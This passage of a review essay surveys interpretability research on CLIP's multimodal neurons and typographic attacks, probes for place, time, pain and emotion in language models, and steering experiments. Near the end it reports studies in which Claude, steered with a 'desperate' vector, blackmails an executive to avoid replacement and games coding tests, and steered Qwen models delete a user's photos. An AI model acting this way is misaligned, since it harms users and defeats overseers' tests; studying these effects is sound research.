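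The responses below zero are harder to explain. Captions about Fortnite rarely mention Trump, but captions about gay rights probably mention him more often than captions about breakfast do, so co-occurrence predicts a positive response to gay rights. It is also hard to infer much from these values, because the network replaces negative values with zero before passing them on, and where it does so, no training signal flows back through the unit. The loss can therefore push a response below zero, but it doesn't directly influence how far below.

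### Typographic attacks

CLIP's most famous failure comes from its response to printed words. If someone writes "iPod" on a label and sticks it on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as an iPod. Goh and colleagues called this a typographic attack and measured it by printing text over 1,000 ImageNet photographs, at a cost of about 7% to 8% of the pixels:

| Printed text | Intended wrong answer | Photographs misclassified that way |
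|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

Captions can explain both why CLIP reads text in images and why the printed word outweighs the object. If a photograph of a chihuahua has "pizza" written across it eight times, its caption probably mentions pizza, so the answer "pizza" may not be a mistake under the training loss.

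"Meow" and "$$$" are more informative than "shark" because neither names the class that CLIP wrongly predicts. A network that only compared printed letters with class names would not misclassify images because of them. CLIP makes these errors because the same units respond to a thing and to the words people use around it. For example, OpenAI describes a finance unit, number 1330, that responds to piggy banks and to strings of dollar signs. This supports the topic account, though a concept of cats would presumably include meowing too.

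Nobody derived the attacks from the loss. The list of contributions in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* credits Alec Radford with first observing that CLIP was learning to read, and with proposing the attacks after the team discovered that it was using text to classify images. The team did, however, successfully predict the network's behaviour from its features when it found the attacks on waste containers, Siamese cats and piggy banks by searching for units sensitive to particular text.

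### What it explains less well

Every model the team examined has a unit for Australia, but not all of them seem to have one for the United Kingdom. The amount of data can't be the whole reason, since English captions surely mention Britain at least as often as Australia. Goh and colleagues suggest that a region is less certain to get its own unit if it fits naturally into a larger region. In models without a UK unit, a Europe unit seems to cover the UK, whereas Australia is both a country and a continent.

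This explanation is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the pattern, and they could have explained a missing Australia unit the same way, by pointing to Oceania. The caption loss requires only that the final vector separate pictures of Britain from other pictures, which can happen without a unit for Britain. The four models also differ in size, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the random starting weights from that of the architecture.

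Units that detect spelling are a problem for the topic account in particular. One responds to "-ing", and its activation falls roughly with the number of letters that would have to change to turn the printed text into "-ing". The team was surprised to find such units so close to the output of a network that can connect words with their meanings. They suspect the units help with words CLIP can't fully read, much as a child spells out an unfamiliar word.

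The caption loss can explain units that respond to written text, although they are not topic features. A photograph of a shop sign often has the shop's name in its caption, so matching the letters lowers the loss even if the network doesn't represent what the name means. Showing that the captions explain a unit therefore doesn't show that it is a topic feature.

Some units respond to things with no topic in common. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, another to Christmas and the word "ass", and a third to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues call these units conjoined, because the things seem to overlap superficially in one form, such as spelling, and the unit then seems to respond to the separate pictures and other associations of each. They don't rule out coincidence, but offer three other possible explanations: the network failed to distinguish the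 two things early in training and never fully separated them, it still fails to distinguish them in some conditions, such as very large type, or sharing a unit saves space.

None of these explanations follows from the captions. People caption pictures of Philadelphia and Manila differently, so the loss favours telling the two cities apart, and other units presumably do. The first explanation relies on the history of training and the last on the limited number of units. An account of CLIP's features must include both factors as well as the loss.

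### The version that wrote captions

In theory, one would expect the early language-modelling version of CLIP to have features like those of the contrastive one, as Goh and colleagues remarked that it did. The best scores under the two losses differ only by a term for how common the caption is. For any caption y and any two images x and x′, both losses therefore ask for the same difference,

log p(y | x) − log p(y | x′).

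An image encoder has to keep the same information at the optimum of either the captioning loss or the matching loss. But real networks fall short of the optimum, and the two losses could then lead them to favor different information. The captioning loss rewards a network for predicting every word, including the phrasing, while the matching loss rewards it only for what distinguishes one caption from the others in the batch.

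The remark is therefore only weak evidence that the form of the loss matters little. Measuring the similarity would require running the same images through both networks and counting how many units in one have a close match in the other. It would also require the same count for two contrastive models with different starting weights, because even contrastive models don't all have the same units.

*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) studies a related system trained without a contrastive loss. The system joins GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, to BEIT, an image encoder trained only on images. Both models stay fixed, and training adjusts only a linear map between them, using captions as the target. For each picture, the team looked for the GPT-J units that contributed most to the first noun of the caption, then worked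 out which words those units promote. For example, a unit that responds to horses promotes words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies".

The units' words scored 23.43 on a standard measure of how well text fits an image, compared with 21.74 for random vocabulary pairings of units and pictures and 23.62 for the system's full captions. The linear map's own output, translated into its nearest words, fitted the pictures no better than random vectors did, so GPT-J itself connects the picture with the words. Removing the 6,400 highest-ranked units, about 1.4% of the total, cut the probability of the noun by 80% on average, while removing as many random units from the same layers had little effect. Some of that difference is expected, because the ranking selects units for their estimated influence on that noun.

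So units that link pictures to related words can arise without contrastive training. GPT-J formed its units from text alone, and a linear map was enough to let pictures activate them. This fits the first step of Goh and colleagues' argument, that text by itself produces topic features. But the units are in a language model, and Schwettmann and colleagues did not test whether they respond to a printed word in a photograph. The study therefore doesn't show that an image encoder would develop unit 244 without a contrastive loss.

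### Do images and captions share features?

Since 2024, researchers have mostly studied CLIP with sparse autoencoders, and at first their results seem to contradict the earlier ones. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained autoencoders on the final vectors of images and captions from CLIP and three similar models. They gave each feature a modality score,

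(average activity on images) / (average activity on images + average activity on captions),

which is 1 for a feature active only on images and 0 for one active only on captions. Most features were close to one end or the other, and the most active features were the most one-sided.

"Multimodal" means different things in the two studies. Goh and colleagues called a unit in the image encoder multimodal if it responds to photographs, drawings and pictures of words. Papadimitriou and colleagues asked whether a feature responds to the outputs of both encoders. Unit 244 could be multimodal in the first sense even if no feature is multimodal in the second.

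The one-sidedness also comes partly from the method. CLIP's image vectors and text vectors lie in separate regions of the space, which is known as the modality gap. The loss need not penalize this gap, because a fixed offset between images and captions can add the same constant to every score, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. An autoencoder that keeps only the strongest features for each input may then select a feature for images and hardly ever for captions, even if the feature's direction has little to do with the difference between them. Papadimitriou and colleagues describe this effect, and they also found pairs of one-sided features that point in similar directions and are active on matching images and captions, such as an image feature for surfboards and a cluster of related caption features.

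Other autoencoders find more features shared between images and captions. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses one that builds its description of a vector in steps. A picture of a zebra and the words "a zebra in the savannah" may activate separate features in the early steps, but they converge on shared ones later. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, trained an autoencoder to favour features that are equally active on images and captions. These shared features carried all of the alignment between the two, and removing the features specific to one or the other closed the modality gap without harming performance. The training favoured shared features, so their existence isn't surprising, but the removal test is good evidence that the matching depends on them, as we would expect from the caption loss.

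One of the models Papadimitriou and colleagues studied, AIMv2, is autoregressive, which makes it the nearest thing to a measured comparison with the version of CLIP that generated captions. Its features were one-sided in much the same way. This is consistent with the form of the loss mattering little, but the models differ in their training data, and some further step must have put AIMv2's images and captions into a common space. A modality score also doesn't show whether two models have the same features.

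Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, sorted the 1,024 coordinates of a CLIP model's final vector into image, text and shared features instead of looking for new directions. A table lists 426 image features, 554 text features and 44 shared ones, but the body of the paper describes the shared features as the majority. The researchers report that text features tend to capture feelings and atmosphere. For one text feature, the top captions are about couples embracing, but most of the top images have only the colour red in common. This feature seems to represent a topic with no good visual counterpart, unlike Goh and colleagues' emotion units, which respond to faces. But single coordinates have no special role in the loss, so it isn't clear that they are natural features to sort.

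### Topics in a sparse CLIP

The most direct support for the topic reading comes from *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026), in which Meta researchers trained a CLIP model to be easier to interpret. They kept the contrastive loss but enlarged the final vector to 55,296 coordinates and prevented them from going below zero. Fewer than 1% of the coordinates were active on any input, and most features responded to both images and captions. Average accuracy on six classification benchmarks was 75.1% to 75.6%, against 75.1% for an ordinary CLIP trained alongside it. However, preventing negative values gives the coordinates a special role, since a rotation would make some of them negative.

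One feature responds to British currency, buildings and food, and the words that activate it most are largely city names. Pound coins and London don't look alike and aren't the same kind of thing, but people mention them in similar contexts. Qin and colleagues saw the same pattern in many features for places. Other features are narrower. Those for dogs and cats respond to photographs, logos and printed words, and one responds only to David Beckham. The word "topic" describes the British feature well but adds little to "dog" as a description of the dog feature.

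Qin and colleagues also saved the model at several stages of training, so we can partly test the guess that conjoined units are left over from confusion early in training. One feature responded first to red fruits and assorted creatures, then to rose hips, and finally to both rose hips and dog roses. So features can keep earlier responses, but rose hips are the fruit of the dog rose, and a good feature for that topic would respond to them anyway. Other features seem to have lost their old responses. One changed from goatees to Ryan Gosling and then to David Beckham, and another from eye make-up to conjunctivitis. Training can therefore repurpose a feature, but these examples don't explain why one unit responds to both Philadelphia and the Philippines. Qin and colleagues also caution that results from their model may not carry over to ordinary CLIP.

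In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) extracted more than 120 nameable concepts from an ordinary CLIP model and used them to search for images and examine bias. The names alone don't show whether the features represent topics or kinds of object. Determining that requires knowing how a feature responds to things associated with its name, which Goh and colleagues tested for Trump.

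### Where CLIP reads

If captions link a photograph of a spider to the printed word, the network could process the two separately and combine them late. Two studies of typographic attacks suggest that it largely does. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) printed the wrong word on photographs and trained two linear probes at each layer, one to identify the object and one to identify the word. The object probe's accuracy rose gradually through the layers. The word probe's accuracy was low in the early layers, then rose abruptly in the second half and ended above 99%.

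Hufe and colleagues then looked for attention heads that concentrate on the part of an image containing text. Removing a set of these, at most 10.1% of all heads, raised accuracy on attacked ImageNet images by up to 22 percentage points and lowered accuracy on normal ones by less than one point. The drop on normal ImageNet images is small partly because the procedure stops adding heads to the set before accuracy there has fallen by one point, but on most other datasets the change also stayed within a point. The team could also strengthen or weaken the attacks by changing how much these heads attended to the image, which is good evidence that the heads carry the printed word to the output.

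To find out what such heads represent, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, trained a sparse dictionary with a separate encoder for each head. In some heads, most features responded to similar-looking pictures, such as those of Siamese cats, while in others most responded to pictures that shared only similar printed text. One of these text features groups "Tamron" with "Tabor", which look alike but have no obvious topic in common. When the team stopped the reading heads from attending to the image, average accuracy across five CLIP models rose from 45.6% to 82.4% on one set of attacked photographs and fell from 81.5% to 80.5% on normal ones.

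These results narrow the topic interpretation. The reading heads seem to represent how words look, like the spelling units in the older models, so the topic must arise where the network combines their output with what it has recognised in the rest of the picture. The results also count against the idea that CLIP recognises objects through words, since it classifies photographs almost as well when it can barely read. Both studies used transformer versions of CLIP, whereas unit 244 belongs to a convolutional one. But the same intervention would work on a feature such as Qin and colleagues' dog feature, which responds to both photographs and printed words. If the two responses come from separate routes, switching off the reading heads should remove the response to the printed word but not the response to photographs of dogs.

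## Place, time, pain and emotion in language models

Language models such as Llama 2 learn from text alone. Researchers have decoded the locations of cities, the death years of historical figures, pain and emotions from the models' internal activity. Some conclude that the models represent these things and not just the words for them (a concept-level reading). But static word embeddings also encode approximate locations and dates, simply because of which words occur near each other. One way to test the conclusion is to repeat each analysis with word embeddings and see what the language model adds.

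### A map inside Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map. They collected six lists of names, ran each name through a model and recorded the residual stream at its last token. They then fitted a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude, or a date. If each row of A is the activity for one name, and the matching row of Y holds its true coordinates or date, the probe's weights are

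W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹ AᵀY,

where λ penalises large weights.

They scored each probe by R², the share of the variance in the true values that its predictions explain, on names left out of the fitting. These are the scores for the smallest and largest Llama 2 models:

| What the probe predicts | Names | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
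| Coordinates of places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Death years of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| Dates of newspaper headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

Probe accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. Asking the model where a place is before giving its name made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models learn coherent representations of the real world and not just "an enormous collection of superficial statistics".

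They also raised an objection to their own result. Llama 2 might have a separate direction for each country and nothing finer. A probe could then predict latitude by weighting each country's direction by that country's latitude. The geography would come from the latitudes used to fit the probe, and the model would represent only which country each place is in.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the fitting. For each place, they measured the share of all places that the probe put closer to its true location than the place itself, which is 0.5 for random predictions. Leaving out the country raised this share from 0.071 to 0.164 for the largest model. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the centre of the data, but not at the right distance. They call this weak evidence that the model has more than country labels, because it could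 also have labels for regions that don't follow national borders.

### The same probes on word vectors

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis for the worldwide places and the historical figures with the same probe, names and scoring, but replaced the model's activity with the average of the static vectors for the words in each name. These averages reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates, compared with about 0.87 for Llama-2-7B, and 0.42 to 0.57 for death years, compared with 0.78. Word associations alone therefore give more than half of the R² obtained from the model's activity, though the gap is large.

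Some of the associations are easy to recognise. In one of the embeddings, the names of eastern places lie closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", those of western places to American universities such as "purdue", and those of southern places to "dengue". Many individual words correlate with latitude or longitude, with coefficients of up to 0.45.

An average of word vectors can't distinguish two people or places with the same name, so Barenholtz also tried Wikipedia2Vec. It has one static vector for each Wikipedia article, learned largely from the words around links to that article. The table compares the representations on the names that have such a vector. Ordering within countries is measured by a correlation, explained below.

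| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | Ordering within countries, latitude / longitude | R², death year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec word vectors, averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.13 / 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia2Vec article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.74 |
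| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.82 |

The article vectors predict death years about as well as Llama-2-7B. Barenholtz reports that they match Pythia-2.8B on places, which is true of R², but their typical error is twice Pythia's. R² depends on squared errors, so putting a few places on the wrong continent can outweigh many small improvements. Pythia probably locates most places more precisely but makes more very large errors.

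The article vectors also have two advantages over a language model, since the right place or person is already identified for them and they were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the names. So Barenholtz doesn't treat them as a fair competitor. They show that once the place is identified, fixed word associations are enough to achieve most of the accuracy.

Llama-2-7B must itself identify which place a name refers to. Its initial vectors, averaged over the name's tokens, reach only 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude on the full dataset, about the same as word embeddings. The rise to 0.88 therefore comes from the later layers, presumably in part because they identify the place.

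### Knowing the country or knowing the position

Barenholtz argues that a probe can have a very high R² without any information about where a place lies inside its country, or when in a century someone died. The country-mean oracle takes the true country of each place and predicts the average coordinates of that country's places in the training data, so it puts Lille and Marseille at the same point. Its R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than that of any Llama 2 model. For death years, an oracle given only the century has an R² of 1.00 to two decimal places.

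Ordering places within countries is a harder test. Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predictions and the true values, then correlated what remained. The oracle scores zero because it gives every place in a country the same answer. The test is also hard for word associations, because places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions, so words for these don't help tell north from south. On the full dataset, Llama-2-7B reached 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, while GloVe reached 0.06 and 0.05. No representation scored above 0.14 for ordering people within centuries. Barenholtz concludes that the language models are better mainly at coarse sorting, which richer word associations would also improve.

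That conclusion probably understates what Llama 2 contains. Barenholtz removed from the model's activity everything that country membership could linearly predict, then fitted a new probe to the rest. The correlations for ordering within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probe had made little use of finer information because it had to fit the whole world at once, and differences between countries dominate the squared error. Also removing what static vectors could predict lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39, so most of the ordering within countries is not linearly predictable from the static vectors.

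Gurnee and Tegmark's US places provide another test within a single country, where the probes scored 0.80 to 0.86. The equivalent shortcut would be to use each place's state. When Gurnee and Tegmark held out whole states, the largest model's error measure rose from 0.121 to 0.188, still far better than random. Barenholtz did not analyse these places, so it is unclear how well word vectors would do on them. The low scores for New York City suggest that the map in these models has little street-level detail.

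When whole continents were left out, every representation did worse than a constant guess at the average. With the Americas missing, Llama-2-7B's median error in longitude was 152 degrees. This is good evidence against two straight axes for latitude and longitude that span the globe, but weaker evidence against a map of some other shape. The theory of word counts predicts that position appears as slow waves, and a sum of waves fitted to Europe, Africa and Asia can be badly wrong in the Americas. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fits flexible curves of position or date to the activity of Llama-2-7B, using Gurnee and Tegmark's US places and release dates. It doesn't assume that the model stores latitude or years as such.

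### A direction for pain

Words about pain are also likely to occur near one another, and the claim about pain concerns something closer to a state of the model. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) wrote 100 sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain, and 100 control sentences about fear, anger, bad news, harmless bodily sensations and neutral events, all ending with "I feel:". In each of 25 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, they subtracted the average activity for the control sentences from the average for the pain sentences, then removed the directions along which the controls varied most.

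On sentences left out of the fitting, the direction separated pain sentences from controls with an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00 across the models. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen pain sentence lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen control, so guessing gives 0.5. Models with only next-token training did about as well as chat models, so later training doesn't seem necessary for the direction to form.

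On the same sentences, Barenholtz got 0.85 to 0.88 from averaged word vectors. A keyword-only baseline scored 0.73, so the sentences differ in vocabulary well beyond the obvious pain words. The word vectors were much worse at separating pain from intense positive experiences (AUC 0.66 to 0.71), whereas Tagliabue and colleagues report that all 25 models could separate the two.

Tagliabue and colleagues also cited the direction's small overlap with fear as evidence that it is specific to pain, but that overlap was small largely because of their choice of controls. The cosine was 0.12 when the controls they subtracted included fear sentences. When they rebuilt both directions by subtracting neutral sentences instead, it rose to 0.58, and the cosine with negative emotion rose from 0.21 to 0.77. Barenholtz found the same pattern in word vectors.

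Feature labels are also a problem for sparse autoencoders. Tagliabue and colleagues tested seven published features labelled "pain" or "pain and discomfort", and only one responded to the contrasts in their sentences.

### Whose pain?

Tagliabue and colleagues found that the pain direction in language models separates mistreatment of the model from the user's suffering, which static word embeddings fail to do. They wrote 420 short conversations in which the user mistreats the model, the user is suffering, or nothing bad happens, and measured activation along the pain direction at the point where the model is about to reply. In standard deviations, the averages were +0.43 for mistreatment, −0.60 for the user's suffering and −0.35 for neutral conversations. Mistreatment scored higher than the user's suffering in every model, by 1.03 on average. In a later version of the paper, they repeated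 the test with four static word embeddings, an idea inspired by Barenholtz's work, and got gaps of 0.06, 0.30, 0.16 and −0.44.

In these conversations, mistreatment always appears in "you" sentences and suffering in "I" sentences. To check whether grammar explained the gap, the team wrote 60 kind sentences addressed to the model, which averaged −0.03. They also changed insults such as "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot", and the response fell in most of the models. The gap therefore doesn't come from the wording alone.

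The case that the direction represents pain is weaker. Conversations in which users described a migraine, a broken arm or a kidney stone had the lowest average of all 21 kinds, −1.43, below small talk. That would be very odd if the direction represented pain in general. It makes more sense if the direction predicts what the next speaker will express, because a person who has just been insulted may answer with hurt, while a person replying to someone with a kidney stone will offer sympathy or advice. Vocabulary may also explain part of the result, since the same conversations ranked between 16th and 21st in the word embeddings.

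Further tests are consistent with the model tracking the next speaker. When the team swapped the roles, so that the user was about to respond to the mistreatment, the gap was still 0.98. It also remained when the speaker was cast as Marie Curie or a talking teapot. When the conversation became a line between two characters in a book, so that the model was neither the target nor the next speaker, the gap shrank to about a fifth of its size by the team's measure. Tagliabue and colleagues consider these tests exploratory, because the model may not adopt a character assigned in one line. Still, next-token training rewards a model for tracking the state of whoever speaks next, so the training objective is a plausible explanation for the gap, which word counts can't explain.

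### Emotion vectors in Claude

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) studied 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics and was told never to use the emotion word or a direct synonym. To compute a vector for each emotion, the researchers averaged the residual stream over that emotion's stories, starting at the 50th token, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the main directions of variation in neutral dialogues. The vector for "desperate" raises the probability of words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt".

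The strongest axis of the emotion vectors correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, and the second at 0.66 with ratings of how intense they are. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising and expect that simple word embeddings might have a similar structure.

Barenholtz's results for emotion support that expectation. The original stories were not available, so Barenholtz used a replication set written by a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had followed the same instructions for 12 emotions. After unsuitable texts were removed, mostly because they named the emotion, 709 stories remained. On new topics, averaged word vectors picked the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8.3% for random guessing and 11.2% for always choosing the most common emotion. Even the static vectors for the 12 emotion words, with no stories to learn from,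 were right 28% to 33% of the time.

Banning a word from a story still leaves the words that occur near it in ordinary text. A story about desperation can mention an arrest, a lost job and a failed marriage without using the word "desperate". Barenholtz found the same in Reddit comments, where leaving out every comment with an emotion word lowered the AUC by only about 0.01. Nobody has run Claude on the replication stories, so these figures don't show how much better Claude would do.

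Word embeddings fall further behind on some other tests of meaning. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave Llama-3-70B descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and had it supply the word. Predictions of how similar people find pairs of concepts, based on the model's internal activity, had a correlation of 0.776 with human ratings, compared with 0.464 for the static embedding fastText. In a task where people choose the odd one out of three pictured objects, the model's representations matched their choices 52.4% of the time and fastText's 43.5%. This is evidence that a model learns more than word associations from prediction, but only the model was given descriptions. A fairer baseline would average the static vectors of the words in each description.

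### Changing only the dose

More training text doesn't remove one limitation of averaged word vectors. If one number in a sentence changes, the average moves by the same amount whatever the other words are. So if changing a number to "8,000" makes a sentence about a drug more alarming, the same change has the same effect on a sentence of equal length about steps on a walk.

Sofroniew and colleagues changed only the number in sentences such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". Just before Claude's reply, the emotion vectors shifted with the dose as one would expect from a person who understood the danger. In a second version, the user feels great after taking the drug and asks for help getting more. As the dose rose from 1,000 to 8,000 mg, the early layers showed no clear difference, but the "terrified" vector became much more active in the later layers. The user's words are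 cheerful, so this increase reflects how the model combines the dose with the rest of the message.

Negation gave a similar result. In the early layers, the vectors responded much the same way at the emotion word whether or not the person was feeling the emotion. By the late layers, the response to the negated version had dropped almost to zero.

These experiments use few templates, but they are enough to refute the view that the vectors are only averaged word associations. The results are easily consistent with an account based on the next-token loss. A reply to someone who has taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol will differ greatly from a reply to someone who has taken 1,000 mg, so a model that distinguishes the two doses predicts the reply better.

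### Why predicting text would require emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues use the training objective to explain why language models represent emotions. Most of the training text comes from people, and what people write or do next often depends on how they feel. An angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one. A model that represents emotions should therefore have a lower loss. Further training then teaches the model to write the part of an assistant, which it does using what it has learned about people.

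By itself, this explanation would fit almost any finding about emotions. It is more informative when it predicts where the vectors should differ from human emotions. A person who receives terrible news stays sad while reading something cheerful. The next-token loss doesn't reward a model for carrying a mood through text that the mood doesn't help predict, and attention lets the model look the mood up again later.

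Claude's emotion vectors fit the second description much better. They respond to the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming phrase, not to any character's lasting state. When a text says that one person is anxious and another calm, the vector for each emotion is active at the emotion word, fades, and becomes active again in later layers when the text refers back to the person with that emotion. Vector activity at the colon before Claude's reply has a correlation of 0.87 with the emotion of the reply, compared with 0.59 for activity at the end of the user's message.

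The team also looked directly for a lasting state. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters expressed, hid or didn't mention one of 15 emotions. On new dialogues of the same kind, its accuracy ranged from 39% to 83%, compared with 6.7% for guessing. But in ordinary documents it responded weakly, and the passages that activated it most had little to do with emotion. A lasting state could still exist in a form that this method misses.

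The model has one set of emotion vectors for whoever is speaking and another, nearly perpendicular set for the other person in the conversation. Both sets work for a user, for Claude and for two invented characters, so neither is specific to the Assistant. Other researchers found similar results for the pain direction in other models.

This evidence supports a moderately deflationary reading of the emotion vectors. When a person's ongoing emotion differs from the emotion relevant to the upcoming text, the vectors mostly represent the latter. "The emotion that matters for what comes next" is therefore a more accurate label than "what Claude feels" or "what the user feels". Sofroniew and colleagues explained this pattern by the training objective and the architecture after they had found it, so it doesn't count as a successful prediction.

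### What post-training changed

Sofroniew and colleagues also compared the model before and after post-training, the further training that made it an assistant. They measured the activity of the same emotion vectors in both versions, just before the Assistant's reply. The measurements from the two versions correlated at 0.83 for neutral prompts and 0.67 for emotionally difficult ones, so much of the pattern was already there after pretraining.

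Post-training made "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable", "gloomy" and "sad" more active, and "playful", "exuberant", "enthusiastic", "spiteful" and "obstinate" less active. The changes were larger in later layers, and those for neutral and difficult prompts had a correlation of 0.90. They look like a general shift in tone away from both flattery and hostility. For example, when a user called Claude basically perfect, the model before post-training said it was flattered, while the post-trained model said such praise made it a bit uncomfortable.

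This comparison assumes that a vector means the same thing in both models. If it does, next-token prediction explains why a "gloomy" vector exists, and post-training explains why it is active when a user asks Claude about being retired. An explanation based on the pretraining loss alone would get the second part wrong.

### Steering preferences and actions

None of the probes shows whether a model uses the information they detect. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons whose weights resemble their probes' directions, and found one in Llama-2-7B whose activity correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Fixing that neuron's activity at different values changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a work appeared. Switching off a neuron that tracked location raised the loss most in sentences such as one calling Mount Etna among the tallest active volcanoes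 in "Europe".

To study emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues first measured Claude's preferences by having it choose between 64 activities, two at a time. They turned the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players by their wins and losses. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (r = 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower (r = −0.74).

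The team then added an emotion vector to the model's activations while it read only half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that used to win half of its comparisons would now win about 77% of them with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the effect of adding a vector closely followed its original correlation with preference (r = 0.85). The added vectors were large, at half the typical size of the activations, and they may change how the model reads an activity's description as well as how much it favours the activity.

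Additions a tenth of that size changed what the model did. In one test, Claude acts as a company's email assistant and learns that an executive is about to replace it and is having an affair. An early version of the model, which the team used because the final one recognised the test too often, used blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding "desperate" raised this to 72%, and subtracting it lowered it to 0%. Subtracting "calm" raised it to 66%. Adding either "happy" or "sad" lowered the rate, so the effect doesn't depend simply on whether the mood is good or bad.

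The "desperate" vector also changed how often the model cheated on coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model cheated in about 5% of runs with the vector strongly subtracted and about 70% with it strongly added. In one example with the vector added, the model's reasoning showed no emotion. The model found that the tests used evenly spaced numbers and wrote a formula that worked only for such numbers.

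The pain direction also changes behaviour in ways its label doesn't suggest. Adding it to neutral prompts made all 25 models write about being trapped, worthless or a failure. Tagliabue and colleagues then trained Qwen 2.5 models not to deny having feelings, and gave them a choice of two buttons. One deleted a user's poems and family photos, and the other did nothing. With the pain direction added, the 32-billion-parameter model chose deletion 75% of the time, compared with 13% for random directions of the same size and never without steering. A sadness vector had nearly as strong an effect, at 59%. But when the other button turned on a lamp, the model chose deletion only 10% of the time with the sadness vector, and 83% with the pain direction.

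We would expect a creature in pain to seek relief. When one button was said to relieve the model's pain with no downside and the other to do nothing, the steered model chose relief 56% of the time, compared with 86% for the unsteered model. When asked which of two buttons was better to press and which was worse, the steered model named the harmful button in answer to both questions on 52% of prompts. Tagliabue and colleagues compare the failure to seek relief with the passivity of animals that can't escape pain, but they allow that steering may simply overload the model's decision-making.

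There is also little sign that the direction has such effects unless researchers add it artificially. In 140 test conversations where the user insulted, gaslighted or dismissed the model, the direction was active without steering, but the model chose the harmful button in 0 of 560 cases. Removing the direction did not change the replies of 24 of the 25 models, though most of those replies had shown no distress before the removal.

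### Does a causal effect refute deflation?

Training can favor a feature only through its effect on the model's output. If next-token training produced the "desperate" vector because desperation helps to predict text, then adding the vector should change what the model writes. Observing that change is therefore no evidence against the objective-based explanation, but it is evidence against the more dismissive idea that a probe has found a by-product the model never uses.

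Even random directions made Qwen delete the photos in 13% of trials, so an effect alone is weak evidence for a label. The label should also fit the effect better than a simpler description does. The pain label fits poorly, because the steered model didn't seek relief and picked the harmful button whichever question it was answering. The effects of "desperate" fit its label well, since desperate people make threats and cut corners, and adding "calm" had the opposite effect.

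A deflationist can reply that the vector only marks passages in which a desperate person is about to speak or act. Adding it makes the model continue the text as such a person would, which in the email test includes blackmail. Sofroniew and colleagues accept much of this. They describe the vectors as part of the machinery the model acquired in pretraining for modelling characters, but argue that they shouldn't be dismissed, because the model does its work by playing the character of the Assistant. That is a good reason to think the vectors matter, but it doesn't settle whether they mean less than their labels suggest.

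Adding the "desperate" vector changed the solution in the coding tasks but not the tone, and in the email test the model picked out the one fact that gave it leverage over the executive. If the vector stood only for a family of words, adding it should mainly have filled the text with those words. To continue a new story as a desperate person would, a model has to connect desperation with the stakes and the available means, so the vector represents more than vocabulary. It may still represent only what a desperate person would do next, but that includes nearly everything in the ordinary concept of desperation except the feeling, which Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim Claude has.

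## Whether an objective can settle what a feature means

A deflationist can accept that Claude's "desperate" vector changes what the model does and still hold that the vector concerns only text. The general argument for this position runs as follows:

1. The loss rewards a model only for matching captions or predicting tokens.
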